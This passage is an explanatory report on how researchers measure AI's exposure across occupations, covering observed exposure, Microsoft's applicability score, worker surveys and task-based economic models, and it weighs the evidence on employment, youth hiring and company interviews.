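The ratings are also old, and assumed a model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. *Who Counts as Exposed?* had seven newer models rate the tasks again, this time for an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. The average score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 when the models relied on their own judgment. When they also had to read news and research about AI, consider working conditions and identify the slowest part of each task, it fell to 0.31.

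The lower average is surprising because AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The models rated more tasks as ones AI alone could speed up, but gave much less credit for software that might be built later. Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version of the index that also includes Claude use, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

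### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory introduced observed exposure in March 2026 as a measure of which workers AI might displace. It combines the theoretical scores with Claude use from the August and November 2025 samples, including API traffic. *Who Counts as Exposed?* sets out the formula. A task scores zero unless it passes two tests:

1. It has at least 100 work-related uses.
2. Its theoretical score is at least 0.5.

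A task that passes both gets a score between 0.5 and 1, depending on how people use Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. The scores are then averaged by working time:

*observed exposure = Σ (task score × share of working time spent on the task)*

An invented insurance clerk with a 40-hour week shows how this works:

| Task | Hours a week | Claude use | Task score | Added to observed exposure |
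|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | 20 | Automated | 1 | 50 points |
| Writing to customers | 8 | Augmentation | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Preparing for phone calls | 8 | 40 conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Filing paper records | 4 | None | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 60%. Task coverage would be 75%, because 40 conversations are enough for a task to count as covered.

The two tests exclude most tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that only 7.6% of the tasks it matched to Anthropic's data score above zero. That is about 1,300 tasks, compared with more than 3,000 that Anthropic observed on Claude.ai in November 2025 alone. The average score across all matched tasks is 0.067, so the tasks that pass average about 0.88 (0.067 ÷ 0.076). The half weight for augmentation therefore lowers the results much less than the two tests do.

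Observed exposure depends on the 2023 ratings as well as on use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, calls it a hybrid measure. If the raters gave a task a score of 0 and AI has since learned to do it, the task still scores zero however often people use Claude for it. So far this excludes little, since only about 3% of Claude use was for tasks rated 0. But the share could grow as models improve, and Massenkoff and McCrory suggested updating the ratings. Observed exposure also doesn't account for whether Claude succeeded, as effective AI coverage does.

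Some occupations score much higher on observed exposure than on task coverage. Anthropic put the observed exposure of data entry keyers at 67%, but their task coverage is only 22%. No task can score more than 1, so keyers must spend at least 67% of their time on tasks that pass both tests. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives came second, at 70.1% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the main tasks of customer service increasingly appear in API traffic, which the 49% figure leaves out.

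Computer and mathematical occupations as a group had an observed exposure of 33%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94%. The group figure weights each occupation by its number of workers, so many people in the group must work in occupations with observed exposure far below the 75% for programmers.

The 94% figure probably counts tasks that need extra software in full. If those tasks counted half, the group could average 94% only by spending at least 88% of its working time on tasks with a score of 1, and GPT-4 gave that score to 13.5% of all tasks. Part of the gap between 33% and 94% may come from software that did not exist when the raters scored the tasks. The rest comes mostly from tasks that had too little work-related use on Claude to count, though people could still often use ChatGPT or specialized products for them.

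### How 30% of workers can have no exposure when 49% of occupations have seen use

Massenkoff and McCrory found that 30% of US workers were in occupations with an observed exposure of zero. This is compatible with the 49% figure, mainly because the 30% is a share of workers, while the 49% is a share of occupations. If there are 800 occupations and 49% have Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 408 are below that threshold. Those 408 could easily employ 30% of all workers, especially since they include large occupations such as cooks.

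An occupation could belong to both groups, because observed exposure has a stricter test for use. Suppose each covered task in an occupation comes up 40 times per million conversations on Claude.ai, which is above the minimum of 15. Across the August and November samples, each task would have about 80 conversations. If 46% of those were for work, about 37 would count toward the 100 that observed exposure requires. Without at least 63 more from the API, every task would score zero. This is most likely in occupations such as travel agent, whose tasks people often bring to Claude for personal reasons.

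People in an occupation with an observed exposure of zero may still use AI. Lifeguards are at zero, but if a lifeguard asks Claude to write a shift schedule, the conversation will probably match a manager's task.

### Microsoft's AI applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) calculates an AI applicability score for each occupation from conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. The researchers analyzed about 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample. Users had rated the other half thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers used those only to study how well Copilot did.

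"Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI" matched Bing Copilot conversations to 332 general work activities from O*NET, such as "Resolve computer problems," instead of its nearly 20,000 tasks. Many occupations can share an activity, so one conversation can count toward all of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose every activity that fit a conversation, whereas Anthropic's method allows only one task per conversation.

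GPT-4o matched work activities separately to what the user wanted and to what the AI did. If a user asks for help with a computer problem and Copilot suggests solutions, the user's goal is to resolve computer problems, and Copilot's action is to "Advise others on the design or use of technologies." The goal counts toward occupations whose workers solve such problems themselves, and the action counts toward occupations whose workers advise other people. On average, a conversation matched about three user goals and six AI actions. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activity in common.

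For the family going to Portugal, this method would separate the goal of planning a trip from the AI's action of giving travel advice. Giving advice is closer to what a travel agent does for a customer, but the method still wouldn't show whether any travel agent used AI.

For each occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues add up the activities that make up at least 0.05% of use:

*applicability score = Σ (completion rate × scope × importance of the activity to the occupation)*

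The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a model judged that the AI finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which the AI could do, or help with, at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose an activity makes up 40% of an occupation by importance. If Copilot completes the task in 80% of conversations and 50% of conversations have at least moderate scope, the activity adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, then average them.

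An activity can pass Microsoft's test more easily than a task can pass Anthropic's, even though Microsoft's 0.05% threshold equals 500 conversations per million and Anthropic's is 15. There are only 332 activities, so the average activity would have about six times the share it needs. There are 19,530 tasks, so the average task in a sample of a million would have only about 3.4 times as many conversations as it needs. Multiplying by completion and scope then lowers Microsoft's scores.

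These are some of the average scores for groups of occupations:

| Group | AI applicability score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Retail sales workers | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

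Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores mainly to compare occupations, because changing the 0.05% threshold would change the scores considerably but the order of the occupations much less. They chose that threshold to limit the number of occupations with none or all of their activities covered, so a score of 0.29 doesn't mean that AI can do 29% of the work.

Retail sales workers score slightly higher than computer occupations, although coding is the most common use of Claude. Retail workers spend much of their time explaining products and answering questions, which chatbots also do. Many of the conversations behind the retail score probably came from shoppers, so the score, like task coverage, is a weak measure of what workers themselves do with AI.

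The applicability scores agree fairly well with theoretical exposure, with a correlation of 0.73 when each occupation is weighted by employment. There are still large differences between measures. Tomlinson and colleagues gave legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, a score of only 0.06, while the version of the index based on Claude use in *Who Counts as Exposed?* put paralegals at 0.86. One possible reason is that few people brought legal work to a free chatbot in 2024.

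People also found it difficult to match conversations to activities. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was about 0.51 between pairs of human reviewers and about 0.40 between a reviewer and the model. The researchers attributed the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often left no single right answer. Broader categories reduce the overlap found in O*NET tasks but don't remove it.

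AI use became more varied in Microsoft's data. In January 2024, 20 kinds of user goal made up three quarters of activity, and by September it took 28. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated a separate score for each month, so pooling samples didn't cause the increase, though it probably caused part of Anthropic's rise from 36% to 49%. They thought new users probably caused it, because other research on Copilot found that individual users' tasks became less varied over time.

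Bing Copilot is a consumer product, and its 2024 data predate most AI agents. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use alongside programs such as Word and Outlook. Between 82% and 89% of its use was for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai in November 2025. A coverage figure from Copilot Chat would show much more accurately which tasks people use AI for in their jobs, though it would miss workers whose employers don't provide the product.

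### The coverage count with ChatGPT conversations

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) comes closest to repeating Anthropic's own coverage count. It used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations. Handa and colleagues had found 4%.

The ChatGPT conversations included relatively less educational work and more tasks from protective services, such as policing and firefighting, so differences in users may explain some of the gap. Differences in sample size or in how conversations were matched to tasks could also explain a lot, because coverage is sensitive to both. Without a common sample size and method, the comparison can't show whether Claude's users bring a wider range of work than ChatGPT's.

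### What workers report

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Users chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all." Anthropic used the midpoint of each band to calculate an average for each occupation, which it calls reported exposure. Occupations with higher observed exposure tended to have higher reported exposure too, but people consistently reported that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implies.

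Anthropic offered two explanations:

- Not everyone does every task in their occupation. An accountant who only prepares tax returns may find that AI can do most of the job, even if it can't do many of the other tasks O*NET lists for accountants.
- The survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

The question was also broader than observed exposure, which counts only tasks with enough use of Claude. It covered all AI products and what they could do, including tasks people had never given them. The answers were also more recent than the usage data, which came from August and November 2025, and models had improved by spring. Using midpoints could widen the gap too. If the lowest band ran from 0% to 20%, an occupation where everyone chose it would have a reported exposure of 10%, while its observed exposure could be zero.

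Reported exposure was lower than theoretical exposure. This is unsurprising because respondents judged what AI could do alone, while a task can get the full theoretical score even if AI only halves the time a person needs.

The sample was far from typical of the workforce. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't. It then excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, which left about 9,700 people. Around 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

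Comparing people within the same occupation would reduce the first imbalance, but not the bias toward frequent users. People who used Claude in more automated ways also reported that AI could do more of their work. They may know more about what AI can do, or they may delegate more because they already trusted it. Either way, their answers don't reliably show what colleagues who rarely use AI would report.

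Almost six in ten respondents placed AI's ability to do their tasks in a higher band for the following year than for the present, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in low-exposure occupations expected about the same increase as people in highly exposed ones.

### Surveys that include people who don't use AI

Representative surveys can show how many people use AI because they include people who don't. Handa and colleagues cite an August 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 39% of working-age US adults had used generative AI and about a quarter used it weekly. These figures include personal use. They are also more than two years old, so the shares are almost certainly higher now.

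Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in Denmark in late 2023. Half of those in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT, and they estimated that it could halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks. Eloundou and colleagues used a similar test in *GPTs are GPTs*, but didn't ask workers to judge their own tasks. Their human raters put 47% of all tasks within reach of a language model with extra software, so a third is fairly low for occupations chosen for their exposure. However, the Danish workers were judging ChatGPT as it was in 2023, without software that might come later.

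These surveys can't replace task coverage, because they give much less detail about what people use AI for.

| Measure | What it counts | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage, single-sample figure (Handa and colleagues) | Occupations | One week of Claude.ai conversations, December 2024 | 36% have use in at least a quarter of tasks, and 57% in at least a tenth |
| Task coverage, pooled figure | Occupations | Claude.ai samples from several reports, up to November 2025 | 49% have use in at least a quarter of tasks |
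| Task coverage with ChatGPT data (*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*) | Occupations | WildChat conversations | 0.4% have use in at least three quarters of tasks |
| Theoretical exposure (Eloundou and colleagues) | Workers | Ratings of O*NET tasks by people and GPT-4, 2023 | 80% are in occupations with at least 10% exposure |
| Observed exposure (Massenkoff and McCrory) | Working time, with groups weighted by employment | Work-related Claude.ai and API use, August and November 2025, plus theoretical scores | 75% for computer programmers, 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, zero for occupations with 30% of workers |
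| AI applicability score (Tomlinson and colleagues) | Work activities, weighted by importance, completion and scope | About 200,000 US Bing Copilot conversations, January–September 2024 | 0.38 for media and communication workers, 0.04 for home health aides and nursing assistants |
| Reported exposure (Anthropic) | Claude users' estimates for their own work | Survey of about 9,700 users, spring 2026 | Higher than observed exposure, lower than theoretical exposure |
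| Use of generative AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Working-age US adults | Survey, August 2024 | 39% had used it |

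## Whether coverage predicts changes in employment and job content

Nobody has shown that pay or employment changes when AI reaches 25% of an occupation's tasks, the threshold behind the 49% figure. In an example from MIT lecture slides (2026), an occupation loses exactly 25% of its tasks to automation. If those tasks needed the most expertise, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall. If they needed the least, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls.

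A covered task isn't necessarily a lost one, either. Workers in an occupation with 25% coverage may still do everything they did before.

### When the remaining tasks are bottlenecks

Many jobs are only worth paying for if every part is done well. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe. Economists call the tasks in such a job complements, because doing one well raises the value of doing the others well.

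Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply:

*output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n*

The worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

Suppose a job has four tasks and a 40-hour week, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it divided by ten. A worker who spends ten hours on each produces 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 1, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and output rises to about 2.4. With these invented numbers, the full sequence is:

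| Tasks done by machine | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 of 4 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 of 4 | – | 1, with no worker |

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labor income can rise under partial automation, because the worker becomes more valuable as the machine takes over more of the job, until it takes over the last task and no paid work remains. Task coverage is an exposure measure that adds up tasks, and they conclude that such measures overstate displacement when the tasks are complements.

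The example is favorable to the worker, because each extra hour spent on a task usually improves the result less than the hour before. A property manager who spends twice as long negotiating a loan won't get terms twice as good. Higher output also doesn't guarantee higher pay. If customers don't want more or better work, an employer can use the time saved to cut staff.

### When the covered tasks are the expert ones

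Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Under these assumptions, if a machine takes over the hardest task, less expert people can enter the occupation, so employment grows and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder to qualify for, so pay rises and employment shrinks.

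Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both jobs, including basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving, and tasks such as checking prices from inventory clerks, who kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
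| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each description were. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive while demand for bookkeeping didn't keep up.

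Occupations that lost tasks also tended to shrink, whatever level of expertise those tasks required, although their wages did not fall. This is the best argument that a count of tasks could predict changes in employment. But Autor and Thompson counted tasks that had disappeared from an occupation's description over four decades, which is a much stricter criterion than whether a task appeared in a week of conversations.

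The bottleneck and expertise arguments can lead to opposite forecasts for the same job, mainly when the remaining tasks are easy. Such tasks may be essential, but if almost anyone can do them, competition from new workers will probably hold pay down. A bottleneck is most likely to raise pay when few people can do the work.

### Removing the covered tasks from each job

In January 2026 Anthropic applied a simple version of the expertise argument to its own data. It removed every task that appears in Claude.ai conversations and compared the average schooling required by the remaining tasks with the average for all tasks.

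O*NET does not list the schooling that individual tasks need, so Anthropic predicted it:

1. A language model turned each task statement into an embedding, or list of numbers.
2. A statistical model learned to predict, from these numbers, the years of schooling typical of the task's occupation, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).
3. The trained model then gave each task its own estimate.

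A task can therefore score well above its occupation if it resembles work done by more educated people. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but their task of searching for relevant laws and court decisions scores 17.7 because it looks like the work of lawyers and paralegals.

The tasks people bring to Claude need an estimated 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing them would leave less skilled work on average, which Anthropic calls deskilling. The effect varies by occupation:

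| Occupation | Examples of covered tasks | Examples of remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5 years), working out costs (13.4) | Issuing tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) |
| Technical writers | Following developments in a field (18.7), reviewing published materials (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production (13.5) |
| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), checking rents against the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architecture firms, meeting with boards |

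If travel agents had only the four tasks in the table, their average would fall from 12.6 years to about 11.8. The average for real estate managers would rise, because Claude covers their routine paperwork and leaves the negotiating. Anthropic suggests that, by Autor and Thompson's argument, pay would fall and employment would grow for travel agents and technical writers, while real estate managers would become fewer and better paid.

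Years of schooling are a poor measure of expertise in some jobs. Anthropic gives the example of an electrician's task, "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components." Its model predicts that the task requires little schooling, but Autor and Thompson would count it as highly expert. Electricians learn much of their trade through apprenticeships, which years of schooling don't capture well. If AI took over an electrician's paperwork and left the wiring, Anthropic's method could show deskilling even though the job had come to require more expertise.

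Another weakness of the forecast for travel agents is that employment could grow only if agencies hired more people to issue tickets and take payments, which travel websites already do. A 2020 study by Michael Webb, which Anthropic mentions, found that when patents described technology for automating an occupation's tasks, its employment and wages later fell.

Removing the covered tasks entirely is also a strong assumption, since Claude is less reliable on complex work. Anthropic's Peter McCrory told Axios that Claude may produce a research overview in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. If that is typical, experts may keep these tasks and do them faster. The exercise is more useful for showing that occupations could change in different directions than for predicting how any one will change.

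### Projected growth and unemployment

Anthropic's main evidence on employment is a March 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory. The study uses observed exposure instead of task coverage, so its results don't describe the 49% of occupations.

They first compared observed exposure with the BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of exposure. At that rate, computer programmers, with an exposure of 75%, would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than an occupation with no exposure. Theoretical exposure alone had no such relationship with the projections.

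Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship between their measure and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment projections slight. Their measure partly matches the projections, but the projected job losses haven't happened yet and may not. They also note that past BLS projections usually got the direction of change right but were little better than extending existing trends.

Researchers measured actual outcomes with the Current Population Survey, a government survey of US households that asks unemployed people about their last job. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, and measured how the gap in unemployment changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap widened very slightly, by an amount they couldn't distinguish from zero.

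The study's method could detect a difference of roughly 1 percentage point. Unemployment among the most exposed workers was about 3%, so a doubling to 6%, as happened to the whole US workforce in the Great Recession, should be visible. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, the rate in the top quarter would reach 43%. The study is good evidence against changes on that scale, but it could easily miss a rise from 3% to 3.5%.

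The exposed workers also earned 47% more than the unexposed workers, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The comparison works only if unemployment in both groups would have moved in parallel without AI. During the pandemic the two rates diverged, because people in hands-on jobs lost work at a much higher rate. A downturn that mainly affected restaurants could hide job losses from AI, and one that mainly affected software companies could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

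### Hiring of people aged 22 to 25

Young people who want a first job can be hard to see in unemployment figures, since many have no previous occupation to report and some stop looking. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month.

About 2% of younger workers started jobs in unexposed occupations each month, and this rate was stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no similar fall.

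The age difference fits the idea that AI takes over junior work first, but Massenkoff and McCrory give several other explanations. Young people who weren't hired into exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to school. Surveys can also misrecord job changes, for instance when a person's occupation is described differently from one month to the next.

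A separate study makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%. They attributed this mainly to slower hiring rather than more people leaving or losing jobs. Payroll records avoid the problem of people misreporting their work, but they don't rule out other causes, such as technology companies cutting back for financial reasons.

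In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for a broader effect by tracking the mix of occupations across the US workforce, and found nothing unusual. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their hiring would barely change the overall mix.

According to Fortune (2026), McCrory still thought in July 2026 that AI mostly makes workers more productive, but noted that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. Fortune cautioned that while cheaper work can create enough new demand to keep people employed, this takes time, and AI may be improving too quickly for the labor market to adjust.

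### Interviews at 58 companies

*Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, November 2026), an Anthropic report with the same title as Microsoft's earlier study, describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026).

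Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it began using an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves.

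Contractors were more exposed than employees. Nine companies reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that many of the contractors were abroad. A survey of US households doesn't capture jobs lost in other countries, so Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment results could miss this effect completely.

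The interviews also give some support to the bottleneck argument. Huxiu reported that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised a company's output and 19% cut its costs. Some companies moved staff to work that AI couldn't do, such as reviewing code and making sales judgments and strategic decisions. A smaller number said AI had led them to hire more. But only 7% of the uses directly benefited employees, so the workers at these bottlenecks may not have received much of the gain.

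Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory chose the companies for variety, from century-old manufacturers to law firms and AI startups, so two thirds is not an estimate for American employers in general. All 58 were Anthropic customers, so large effects are probably more common among them than at other companies. A manager also can't know how many people the company would have hired without AI, and may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI when weak sales had more to do with it.

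Anthropic saw a similar change in its own workforce, where Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hires. That share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026), while the company tripled in size over a year. Because the company grew so much, the number of junior hires may have fallen far less than their share.

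In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which cites the Guardian, outside researchers questioned the framing of the report and the motives behind it, and the report came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. An AI company has an interest in showing that its product can do the work of employees.

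### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs economists saw no economy-wide link between AI exposure and labor market outcomes. They also found, however, that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year. These companies may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused the cuts.

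Goldman Sachs has also estimated that AI reduced monthly US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs over a year, CBS News reported. That is about 190,000 jobs in an economy with roughly 160 million. Even if each missing job had left a worker in the most exposed quarter unemployed, that group's unemployment rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point. The estimate is therefore compatible with Massenkoff and McCrory's study, which found no clear rise in unemployment.

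*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare pay and employment in more and less exposed occupations from 2015 to 2025. It covered 321 occupations. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the highly exposed ones, with no detectable effect on employment. Apollo suggests that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

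If Apollo is right, studies of unemployment and hiring miss the main effect. But the decline was concentrated among the lowest earners: 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. This is surprising, because people use Claude mostly for better-paid work. Pay in low-wage jobs also rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and if that surge faded at different times in different occupations, the fading could look like an effect of AI in the comparison.
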